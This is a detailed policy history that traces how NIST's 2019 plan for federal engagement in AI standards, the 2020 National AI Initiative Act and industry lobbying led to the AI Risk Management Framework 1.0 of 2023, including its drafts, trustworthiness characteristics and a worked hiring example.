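# From Walter Copan's standards groundwork to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

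## NIST, Walter Copan and the 2019 plan for AI standards

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that organisations can use to find, assess and treat the risks of artificial intelligence systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 in January 2023 because Congress had required it to in a law that took effect two years earlier. Before that law existed, in August 2019, NIST sent the White House *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for AI. Walter Copan was NIST's director at the time. Whether the framework grew out of this plan depends on what NIST wrote in the plan, especially about risk.

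### A standards agency without regulatory powers

In its announcement of the plan, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, NIST described itself as a nonregulatory agency that works on measurement science, standards and technology. It cannot license or ban an AI system or fine the company that made it. Its influence depends on other people's decisions. For example, a company may adopt a NIST test because customers ask for the results, or a government buyer may write the test into a contract.

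Two older projects show how this works. In 1992 NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, which gave researchers in search technology shared data and a common way to score their systems. More than 250 groups have taken part. NIST also devised test methods for rescue robots that let buyers compare models. By 2019 ASTM International, a private standards body, was turning those methods into formal standards.

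AI risk gives a standards agency like NIST plenty to do, because a rule is hard to apply when people don't agree on how to measure what it requires. NIST quoted an example from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The law may require transparency in judicial decisions, but without a standard that defines algorithmic transparency and a way to measure it, a court can hardly judge whether an AI system complies.

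As NIST used the term, a technical standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Private organisations write most standards in the United States. Federal agencies tell the standards committees what they need and lend them technical experts. Agencies may later cite a finished standard in a purchase or build it into a regulation, but nobody has to follow it until a law or contract requires it. The White House budget office explained in a policy called Circular A-119 that this arrangement saves the government the cost of writing its own standards and gives it the use of private expertise. Without naming a country, NIST contrasted the American approach with that of governments that manage standards centrally and use them to favour domestic industry, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace".

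### How NIST made the plan

Copan was both NIST director and Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Dr. Walter Copan*, he was confirmed on 5 October 2017, after a career as a technology executive in companies, government and nonprofit bodies. He left office in January 2021. As director, he also sat on the White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to NIST's *Explainable AI Workshop* page.

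On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. The plan had to cover the government's priority needs, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities and obstacles for American leadership. Three days after Trump signed the order, NIST (2019) published Copan's response. He argued that people would adopt AI only if they saw it as trustworthy, and that NIST had a "critical role" in federal standards work.

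On 1 May NIST published a request for information on eighteen topics. One was whether the existing federal approach, in which the private sector leads, was adequate for AI. Several interested parties found the 31 May deadline too tight, so NIST extended it to 10 June. NIST received 97 comments.

More than 400 people followed a workshop on 30 May, about half of them at NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and the rest by webcast. Copan gave the opening remarks. *NIST Holds Workshop for AI Standards Development Effort; Walter Copan Quoted* (Edwards, 2019) quotes him as saying, "We're living in an environment where there's concern." He presented standards and tools as a way to get the most from AI while keeping it safe, private and secure. The first panel included speakers from Microsoft and Nvidia, the White House's Lynne Parker, and a moderator from the Center for Data Innovation.

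NISO's *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) gives a less official view, from a participant whose organization writes standards for libraries and publishers. It describes a political climate of "low-to-no regulation" in which every speaker on the opening panel wanted to balance standards with innovation. In the small-group sessions, participants argued over how much human oversight AI systems need and whether a standard should be a technical specification, a measured outcome or perhaps a licence. They agreed most on ethics, where many wanted government agencies to develop ethical standards and tie them to the technical ones.

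NIST published a draft on 2 July and took comments until 19 July. Copan said in the announcement that the federal government had an "important role" working alongside companies and universities. More than 40 organisations replied. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists Microsoft, IBM, Intel, several trade associations, and defence and homeland security offices among them.

Some of the comments changed the text. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Center for the Governance of AI, which are all concerned with the long-term effects and security of AI, submitted *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). It proposed a new point of consensus, that standards should help AI systems work in a "robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". This point is missing from NIST's July draft but appears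 word for word in the final version. NIST also added security to the purposes of testing, as the comment requested. The comment asked for accountability and fairness to be added to the list of what makes AI trustworthy, but NIST added only accountability.

NIST submitted the plan on 9 August, one day before it was due. The publication record lists Elham Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman as authors. Federal News Network called Tabassi, then acting chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the lead author. Tabassi was also the contact for the request for information. Copan, who ran NIST, is not listed as an author but spoke for the plan in public. When NIST announced it on 12 August, Copan said it would lead to federal support for standards that are "flexible and inclusive".

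### What the plan contains

NIST sorted the standards AI needs into nine areas: terminology and concepts, data and knowledge, human interaction with AI systems, metrics, networking, methods for testing and reporting performance, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. It treated ethics, governance and privacy separately, as subjects for non-technical standards that could inform policy. NIST was less enthusiastic about ethics standards than the workshop's participants had been. It acknowledged broad agreement that ethical considerations belong in AI standards, but doubted whether there was yet enough scientific and technical basis to include them, and wanted specialists in law and ethics to consider such questions.

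The 2019 plan relies heavily on an argument about timing. If a committee writes a standard before people understand the technology, the standard may not fit its purpose and may hold back better designs. If the committee waits too long, companies with an early lead have already built their infrastructure and have the market power to keep a new standard out. Both mistakes hinder innovation, so NIST wanted standards bodies to review and update their work regularly. It also preferred standards that specify the performance a system must reach and leave the method open.

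Agencies could choose among four levels of engagement. *Monitoring* means following a standards effort from outside. *Participating* means commenting on drafts and contributing to important ones, perhaps as an observer on a committee. *Influencing* means building relationships with the main companies and foreign participants and supplying expertise. *Leading* means convening the group, editing the standard or sitting on the organisation's board. Before choosing, an agency was to work out how it would use AI, survey existing standards, and use those that were good enough.

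NIST did not specify which organisations agencies should join, although the order had asked it to. An appendix lists many organisations and their projects, but NIST wrote that it "intentionally" singled out none for priority, since federal policy leaves that decision to each agency. The three groups had asked NIST to name organisations and standards beside each area in the status tables. NIST added a few example standards in footnotes.

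The plan ends with four recommendations to the federal government:

1. Improve knowledge and coordination among agencies. A White House subcommittee should appoint a standards coordinator, and agencies should train staff in standards work and give them a career path in it.
2. Promote research on how to build trustworthiness into standards and the tools that go with them, such as metrics and data sets.
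3. Expand partnerships with the private sector, including shared benchmarks, test environments and wider access to government data.
4. Work with other countries: promote American priorities, exchange information with "like-minded countries", and track what foreign governments are doing.

NIST suggested a lead agency for many of the actions under these headings but set no budgets or deadlines.

### What NIST wrote about risk

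Risk management is one of the nine areas, but the details suggest that its inclusion was not a first sketch of the later framework. In its table of the state of standardisation, NIST marked eight areas, including risk management, as having standards both available and in development. Only trustworthiness had none available yet. However, the "available" column included standards written for other technologies, and NIST's example for risk management was ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on information security. The standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, appears in an appendix as a project at the proposal stage.

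NIST judged some areas ready for standards work, including terminology, data, metrics and performance testing. It considered safety, risk management and some aspects of trustworthiness, such as explainability and security, to be in their "formative stages" and in need of research first. By that assessment, a full AI risk management standard in 2019 would have been the kind of premature standard NIST warned against.

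The plan's second recommendation therefore includes an item to "conduct research to inform standardization of risk management strategies", covering ways to identify, monitor and mitigate risks. For the recommendation's other three items, NIST suggested the Commerce Department, which in practice meant NIST itself, as a lead or joint lead. For the item on risk management it suggested only "research funding agencies".

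In its July draft, NIST left "system owners", meaning the organisations that run AI systems, to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute and its two co-signers wanted the sentence removed. They objected that an owner may bear only part of the harm its system causes, while other people bear the rest, and that the law already limits what an owner may choose. A maker of self-driving cars, for instance, has to follow existing regulations and standards whatever level of risk it would accept on its own. NIST kept the sentence but amended it. In the final version, "system owners and users" make the decision "within existing regulations and policies". This answers the point about the law but does less to address harm to people such as pedestrians, who neither own nor use the car, though NIST did write nearby of managing risk to "individuals, communities, and society at large".

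NIST did not propose to write a risk management framework for AI anywhere in the plan's main text or six appendices, or recommend that anyone else write one. On the last day for comments on the draft, BSA (2019), a trade association of software companies, had asked NIST to consider convening companies and other interested parties to develop an "AI Lifecycle Risk Management Framework". BSA argued that individual standards and tools deal with particular risks at particular phases of development, and that nothing yet covered the whole life of a system. It proposed a voluntary set of standards, practices and procedures, organised by phase, for reducing risk at reasonable cost. This proposal is much closer to what NIST released in 2023 than anything in the plan. NIST submitted the plan three weeks later without it. The short interval and the view that risk management was not ready may both have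 contributed, but NIST did not explain the omission in the plan.

### Reception

Industry had backed the project from the start. In its reply to the May request, BSA wrote that it "strongly supports" NIST's effort, and Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives, praised the emphasis on private-sector leadership in Trump's order. The finished plan gave them little to object to. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *NIST's Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019), said NIST had created an opportunity for industry to lead on standards for explainability, bias, risk management and safety. The firm added that these non-binding standards mattered to companies because regulators could later build on them. A standard can define the outcome that a regulation then requires. EPIC, a privacy organisation, published a neutral summary in *NIST Publishes Plan For AI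 Technical Standards* (2019).

In an interview with Federal News Network, Tabassi defended the light touch, saying that standards "should not be over-prescriptive" or they would stifle innovation in a fast-moving field. Tabassi also acknowledged a gap in trustworthiness, saying that agencies need AI systems that can explain how they reached a result. A single standard for explanations would not be enough, Tabassi said, because a patient and a technician looking at the same brain scan need different explanations. NIST was already preparing guidance on explainable AI and on attacks against machine learning.

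AI Business' *The US government wants to set standards in AI*, which covered the plan, noted that critics had faulted Executive Order 13859 for lacking detail and adding no funds for AI research, while China was reportedly spending tens of billions of dollars. The criticism about funding fits the plan too. The House Appropriations Committee later commended NIST for the plan and encouraged it to carry out the recommendations "as appropriate". NIST's March 2022 *A Report to Congress* showed progress on coordination. The subcommittee had made Tabassi the government's AI standards coordinator, and a working group of agencies had existed since April 2021. But the coordinator's survey of federal agencies found that their direct participation in AI standards work was "minimal". Some agencies thought it would be worthwhile to do more but lacked the resources.

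## From the plan to the law, August 2019 to January 2021

The plan called for research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, and NIST did some of that research itself in the seventeen months before Copan left. In the same period, Congress passed a law requiring NIST to develop an AI risk management framework, an idea NIST had left out of the plan.

### NIST's research on trustworthy AI

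The largest study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), measured whether face recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The NIST researchers ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

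A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists and gives a score for how alike the faces are. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as the same person. A false positive occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false negative when two photographs of one person score below it. Most operators use a single threshold for everybody, so if an algorithm tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, members of that group get more false positives.

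Patrick Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rate. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. The team did not investigate causes, but in NIST's announcement Grother called results like these an "encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might help.

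The team also tested searches of a single photograph against an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. African American women had higher false positive rates in these searches, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. A false match can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation. Grother and colleagues advised system owners to know their own algorithm and preferably to test it on their own images. Owners could use such tests to decide how much risk was acceptable, which NIST had left to them in the plan.

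The study came after the plan but doesn't seem to have resulted from it. It was the third report from an ongoing test programme, and the researchers said they did it because of earlier studies and public claims of bias.

NIST's other work from this period is closer to the plan. In October 2019 it published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, such as corrupting the data from which a system learns, to give researchers and companies a common vocabulary. In August 2020 it released a draft called "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence". Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, users should be able to understand them, and they should reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when its confidence in the result is high enough. NIST opened a series of workshops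 on trustworthy AI on 6 August 2020, and at one on 18 August participants discussed what bias in AI is and how to measure it.

In its 2022 report to Congress, NIST presented the taxonomy and the workshops as steps in carrying out the plan. This is credible, since the plan asked for research and shared tools of this kind. But NIST also wrote that it chose its topics based on its legal mandates and the needs of industry, other agencies and researchers, so it might have done much of the work anyway.

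### The bill and where its framework clause came from

On 12 March 2020, seven months after NIST submitted the plan, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). According to *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership* (McLaughlin, 2020), the bill was to create a national programme for AI research, education and standards, at a cost of nearly $6.5 billion over five years. Senator Martin Heinrich had put forward the same general idea in 2019, when he drafted the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* as an amendment to that year's defence bill.

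Section 301 of H.R. 6216 set out NIST's part, including a duty to develop a voluntary risk management framework within two years. In the endorsements that accompany the House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), BSA, IBM and Workday singled out this requirement. BSA, the software trade association, predicted that a framework would "enhance public trust" in AI systems. IBM praised the "risk assessment framework through NIST", and Workday, which makes business software, was "particularly pleased" with the requirement. IBM and Workday were both members of BSA, so these were not three independent endorsements. Other endorsers wrote about research funding, coordination or the workforce.

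BSA proposed the framework in the spring of 2019 in *Developing a Federal Artificial Intelligence Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), its reply to NIST's first request for information, and again in July. NIST therefore had the idea for about two months before it finished the plan. This makes it less likely that NIST left the framework out for lack of time, and more likely that it did so because it thought risk management was not ready for standardisation.

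The bill's wording is very close to that of BSA's 2019 reply. BSA wanted a voluntary set of "standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures, and processes" for reducing risk, and the bill lists the same six things in the same order. BSA also wanted common definitions of terms such as fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency, and the bill required them, naming the same four terms.

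The clause and BSA's text probably both derive from an older text, so their similarity doesn't show that BSA wrote the clause. The six terms also appear, in that order, in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, which gave NIST a lasting role in reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. That law also forbids NIST to require "specific solutions", a phrase that H.R. 6216 repeats. BSA named NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for managing such risks, as its model. The evidence suggests that the AI framework began as an extension of NIST's cybersecurity work, with BSA as its most persistent advocate.

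### Two routes through Congress

Supporters pursued the framework through the spending process as well as through the bill. On 1 June 2020 BSA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology centre and three other technology associations wrote to the leaders of the House subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2020). They asked for report language, the written instructions that accompany a spending bill, directing NIST to begin developing an AI risk management framework. Representatives Brenda Lawrence and Will Hurd had already proposed such language.

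The groups argued that AI can cause serious harm when it fails or produces biased results in decisions about credit, housing or jobs. They wrote that because the risks depend on the application, no single technical or policy solution would work, and organisations needed a way to manage risk throughout a system's life. On trade, they argued that other countries were considering their own AI policies and that a NIST framework could influence those policies to the benefit of the United States.

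Congress gave the groups what they had asked for. In July the House Appropriations Committee (2020) directed NIST to set up a process to "identify the necessary steps needed to develop a framework". The final explanatory statement, in the Congressional Record (2020) of 21 December, went further, directing NIST to establish a process "for the development of an AI Risk Management Framework" and to decide within 180 days how it would involve companies and other interested parties. The statement was not a statute, but Congress told the agencies that they "shall follow" its directions. Trump signed the spending act on 27 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2021 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. This gave NIST instructions to develop the framework five days before the 2020 Act became law.

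H.R. 6216 never left the House Science Committee, as LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) shows. Its contents became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which passes almost every year and often carries unrelated measures. Kendra Horn, a Democrat from Oklahoma, offered an amendment based on the bill when the House Armed Services Committee (2020) worked on the defence act on 1 July. The committee packaged it with other amendments, including one on support for the families of special forces. The House passed the defence act on 21 July, and in the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020), Johnson welcomed the AI provisions.

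The House and Senate then had to agree on one text. On 8 September, BSA and three other groups asked the leaders of both armed services committees to keep the framework clause, in letters also published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020). The negotiators kept it, and the House passed the agreed version in December, as the House Science Committee (2020) announced. Trump vetoed the defence act over other matters, including legal protection for social media companies and the renaming of military bases. Congress completed its override on 1 January 2021, in the last weeks of Copan's directorship.

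### What changed between the bill and the law

Section 5301 of the 2020 Act sets out NIST's duties and appears in the U.S. Code as *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020). The law has six requirements for the framework, down from seven in the bill.

| H.R. 6216, March 2020 | Section 5301, January 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. Provide standards, guidelines and practices for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems and mitigating risks *to* them | 1. Provide them for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing trustworthiness and mitigating risks *from* AI systems |
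| 2. Establish common definitions for "aspects and levels" of trustworthiness | 2. Establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, now including interpretability |
| 3. Provide guidance and implementation steps | Removed |
| 4. Provide sector-specific case studies | 3. Provide case studies, with no mention of sectors |
| 5. Align with voluntary consensus standards, including international ones, "to the fullest extent possible" | 4. Align with international standards, "as appropriate" |
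| 6. Incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices | 5. Unchanged |
| 7. Do not require specific solutions, or specific information or communications technology products or services | 6. Do not require specific information or communications technology products or services |

The change from "to" to "from" in the first requirement matters most. An attacker who corrupts training data creates a risk to an AI system, while wrongly rejected loan applications are a risk from one. Read literally, the bill described a framework for protecting AI systems, roughly as a cybersecurity framework protects computer networks, whereas the law covers the protection of people and organisations from AI systems. BSA had written in 2019 of risks that AI systems "may pose", so the law is closer than the bill to BSA's request on this point.

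Most of the other changes gave NIST more freedom. It no longer had to write implementation steps or define levels of trustworthiness, which might have become a rating scale. It could decide how far to follow international standards. The law also dropped the ban on requiring specific solutions, though this probably made little practical difference because the framework is voluntary. Elsewhere in the section, the bill said that NIST's director "shall" support research on measuring trustworthy AI, while the law says "may", but developing the framework remained mandatory.

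At least some of this rewriting probably happened after the House vote in July. In their September letters, the industry groups cited the framework clause as Section 5301(b), but in the law it is subsection (c). It follows a new statement of NIST's mission in AI, which includes guidelines for testing data and applications for bias.

Congress also disagreed with NIST about what trustworthiness includes. In 2019 NIST had declined to add fairness to the plan's list and had doubted whether ethics was ready for technical standards. The law requires definitions of fairness and ethics, along with explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, bias, validation, verification and interpretability. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, noted that fairness and ethics "are not usually within NIST's ambit". It thought the mandate fitted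 NIST's existing work on trustworthy AI but added a firmer timetable and specific elements.

NIST had until 1 January 2023, two years after the law took effect. The law required it to "work to develop, and periodically update" the framework with public and private partners, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Section 5301 contains no penalty for missing the date.

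### The money

The 2020 Act authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising by about 10% a year to $93.7 million in 2025. The amounts match those in H.R. 6216. They total about $391 million, or roughly 6% of the nearly $6.5 billion that McLaughlin reported for the whole bill. They cover everything in Section 5301, including guidance on data sharing and documenting data sets, and the Act sets no separate amount for the framework.

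An authorisation permits Congress to spend money but does not provide it. For fiscal year 2021, the Congressional Record shows an increase of at least $6.5 million over the previous year for NIST's AI research. The House committee had wanted at least $10 million. Congress set no total for AI to compare with the authorised $64 million, but the guaranteed increase was about a tenth of that sum.

### Evidence that the plan influenced Congress

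The plan's effect on Congress is clearest in the House spending report of July 2020. The House Appropriations Committee commended NIST for the plan and directed it to develop a career path for federal employees who work on AI standards and to study what foreign governments and standards organisations were doing. Both ideas come from the plan's recommendations. The committee also wanted a progress report, which became the document that NIST dated 1 March 2022. A related instruction in the same House report set a 180-day deadline, which ran out in June 2021.

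The committee's instruction on the risk framework is in a separate paragraph that does not mention the plan. The instruction and the plan share the phrase "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", but Trump had already used it in the February 2019 order that called for the plan. The committee could have taken the phrase from either the plan or the order.

The 2020 Act most closely matches the plan on standards. NIST had recommended that the government "strategically engage" with other countries on AI standards, and both H.R. 6216 and the Act use those two words for NIST's part in developing voluntary consensus standards, including international ones. The Act also calls for "fit-for-purpose" standards, which recalls NIST's warning about writing them too early. The drafters may well have consulted the plan, but they could also have been describing what NIST already did, since NIST later said the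 clause on engagement reinforced its "traditional and ongoing role".

The evidence is weaker for the framework clause. Neither the findings in H.R. 6216 nor Section 5301 mentions the plan. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Johnson thanked "the many stakeholders who advised us" and Lucas credited "stakeholders and federal agencies", according to the House Science Committee (2020). NIST was quite possibly one of those agencies, and its staff may have helped with the clause, but neither sponsor named NIST or the plan.

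The five industry groups came closer to making a connection. In their June letter, they said that work on a framework would be "in concert with" the plan, meaning compatible with it. They argued that NIST should do the work because of its experience with risk frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. NIST completed its Privacy Framework in January 2020, under Copan. That project may have done more than the plan to persuade Congress that NIST could write a framework for AI.

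In its 2022 report, NIST listed the Act's framework mandate among the steps that carried out the plan's first recommendation. But that recommendation concerns knowledge and coordination among federal agencies and doesn't include a risk framework, and the mandate came from Congress. The listing is better evidence of how NIST organised its report than of why Congress acted.

NIST has acknowledged a different influence from Copan's time, Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020. The order set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI, including that it should be accurate, safe and understandable. In *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, NIST says it later reflected these principles in the AI RMF, which it attributes to the 2020 Act. It lists the 2019 plan separately, under the order that called for it, and does not connect it with the framework.

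## How NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2023

The 2020 Act took effect in the month Copan left NIST, so others there had to write the framework. Elham Tabassi, an author of the 2019 plan and the government's AI standards coordinator, led the work. In written testimony to Congress, *Trustworthy AI* (2022), Tabassi described also heading NIST's programme on trustworthy and responsible AI. NIST's publication record lists Tabassi as the author of the finished framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (Tabassi, 2023).

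### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST began with a request for information on 29 July 2021, almost seven months into the two years Congress had given it. A concept paper followed in December. NIST published a first draft on 17 March 2022 and a second on 18 August, invited comments on both, and held three workshops. On its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST counts more than 240 contributing organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST (2022) lists panellists from Microsoft, Wells Fargo and Accenture for a March session on governance, and speakers from IKEA's retail business, Amazon Web Services and a Singapore government agency for a session in October.

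Tabassi testified before a House subcommittee on 29 September 2022, the last day for comments on the second draft, and said the target for release was January. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Randy Feenstra, praised a "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative" process (hearing transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Tabassi's written testimony used the same words. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the date in the law. NIST had been announcing a January release since the first draft, so the delay was probably planned.

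### What changed between the drafts

| | First draft, March 2022 | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the four functions | Map, Measure, Manage, Govern | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | Same as second draft |
| Categories and subcategories | 16 and 44 | 19 and 60 | 19 and 72 |
| What counts as AI | Processes that learn from data | Machine-based systems that produce outputs for "human-defined objectives" | Same, without "human-defined" |
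| Trustworthiness | Twelve items in three classes | One list of seven characteristics | Same seven, with fairness moved from third to last |
| Catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Stop development and deployment | Same, slightly reworded |

The first draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), divided trustworthiness into technical characteristics such as accuracy, "socio-technical" characteristics such as privacy, and guiding principles. Fairness was a guiding principle, and users had to measure only bias. In the second draft, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), NIST gave fairness the same rank as safety or security but still asked users to evaluate only "computational bias". In version 1.0, NIST asks them to evaluate both fairness and bias.

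NIST also removed a demanding test. In the first draft, it asked users to establish that a system's benefits outweighed its risks, ideally through an independent third party or experts who had not built the system. In the second draft, it asked only that users base any such comparison on the size and likelihood of the impacts. Version 1.0 has no such item, and users still decide whether to go ahead, but by their own criteria.

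NIST did not explain in the drafts which comments had led to which changes, but some changes match notes that Chris McClean of Avanade, a technology consultancy, wrote in the margins of both drafts. McClean wanted a clear distinction between security (preventing attacks) and resilience (continuing to work after a failure), and NIST made one in the second draft. McClean also objected that the first draft's account of safety covered only physical harm, and NIST added psychological harm to the second draft, then removed it from version 1.0. After McClean pointed out that an organisation ranks its risks by measuring them, not by deciding how much risk it will tolerate, NIST moved its advice on ranking out of the part on tolerance. Other commenters may have raised the same points, so the matches don't prove that Avanade caused these changes. NIST also rejected some of McClean's advice, keeping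 the term "privacy-enhanced" even though McClean thought it sounded like "a marketing slogan".

### The finished framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. It gives no formula for combining them, and users may describe either one in words instead of numbers. Consequences can be good as well as bad, so the framework also covers finding ways to increase benefits.

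NIST identifies three kinds of harm. Harm to people includes lost rights, injuries and lost economic opportunities, as well as discrimination against a group and damage to democratic participation. Harm to an organisation includes security breaches, financial losses and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem affects connected systems such as global finance, supply chains or the natural environment.

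A trustworthy system, in NIST's account, has seven characteristics:

- **Valid and reliable:** evidence shows that it does what its intended use requires, and it keeps doing so over time.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.
- **Secure and resilient:** it keeps out unauthorised users and can withstand or recover from unexpected events.
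- **Accountable and transparent:** people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** its design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its developers and users deal with discrimination and unequal effects.

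NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since an inaccurate system isn't trustworthy, however secure it is. The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are scarce, which can make its decisions less fair. NIST asks organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and justify the result, but doesn't rank the characteristics.

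The practical part of the framework, called the Core, has four functions. NIST divides each into categories and then subcategories, which are short statements of an outcome to achieve.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of attention to risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and its possible effects | 5 | 18 |
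| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds to failures | 4 | 13 |

Organisations may use all 72 subcategories or choose among them. Govern applies throughout, and most users would then start with Map, though NIST allows any order. NIST also expects users to repeat the work as conditions change. A companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome. FedScoop (2022) reported that the first version of the Playbook, released with the framework's second draft, covered only two functions.

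### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose that in 2023 an employer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants, so that recruiters read only the highest-ranked applications.

Under Govern, the employer works out which discrimination and privacy laws apply, makes a named executive responsible for the decision, and trains its recruiters. It adds the software to an inventory of its AI systems and plans what to do if the supplier's product fails. The employer can reuse most of this work for the next AI system it buys.

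Under Map, the employer writes down what the software is for, which is choosing whom to interview, not whom to hire. It also records whom the software affects, including applicants who never chose to use it, and how much risk it will accept. It then looks for likely sources of bias, which NIST sorts into three types. The supplier may have trained the software on past hiring decisions that favoured men, which is systemic bias. The training data may include too few older applicants, which is statistical bias. Recruiters may trust a high ranking without reading the application, which is human-cognitive bias. The employer estimates how likely and how serious each effect is, then makes a first decision about whether to continue.

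Under Measure, the employer tests the software on applications like those it receives, with help from people who did not build it. If the software selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women, the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. US federal guidelines at the time generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. NIST sets no threshold of its own, but tells organisations to follow existing rules where there are any. The employer also checks privacy and security, records any risk it can't measure, and gives applicants a way to report problems and appeal.

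Under Manage, the employer chooses from the four responses NIST lists: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. It might have the supplier change the software and then test it again, or it might go back to having recruiters read every application, since NIST asks users to consider alternatives without AI. If the employer decides to use the software, it gives someone the authority to switch it off, monitors the results, and tells the people affected about errors. It would return to Map for a new type of job or an updated version of the software.

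### Three lists of what makes AI trustworthy

| Property | 2019 plan | Section 5301 | AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Both | Neither | Reliability named; accuracy included under it |
| Validation and verification | Neither | Both | Validity named; verification is part of testing |
| Robustness and resilience | Resilience | Robustness | Resilience named; robustness included under validity and reliability |
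| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability and interpretability | Explainability | Both | Both |
| Accountability and transparency | Accountability | Transparency | Both |
| Privacy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness and bias | No, but objectivity | Both | Both |
| Ethics | No | Yes | No |

The final list is close to a combination of the other two. Accuracy, reliability and accountability were in the plan but not in the Act. Privacy, fairness, bias and transparency were in the Act but not in the plan's lists. In both drafts, NIST also compared its terms with those of the OECD's AI principles, the European Union's proposed AI Act and Executive Order 13960.

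The framework does not list ethics as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, although Congress had asked NIST to define the term. NIST had doubted in 2019 that ethics was ready for technical standards, and it wrote in the first draft of the framework that there is "no objective standard for ethical values". Version 1.0 refers to ethical norms in several places but does not define them.

### What NIST kept and what it borrowed

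The framework resembles the plan in its general approach. It is voluntary, NIST developed it by consensus in an open process, and it describes outcomes without dictating methods. As in the plan, organisations largely decide how much risk to accept, within the law. In version 1.0, NIST describes the framework as consistent with AI efforts called for by the 2020 Act, the National Security Commission on AI (an advisory body) and the plan.

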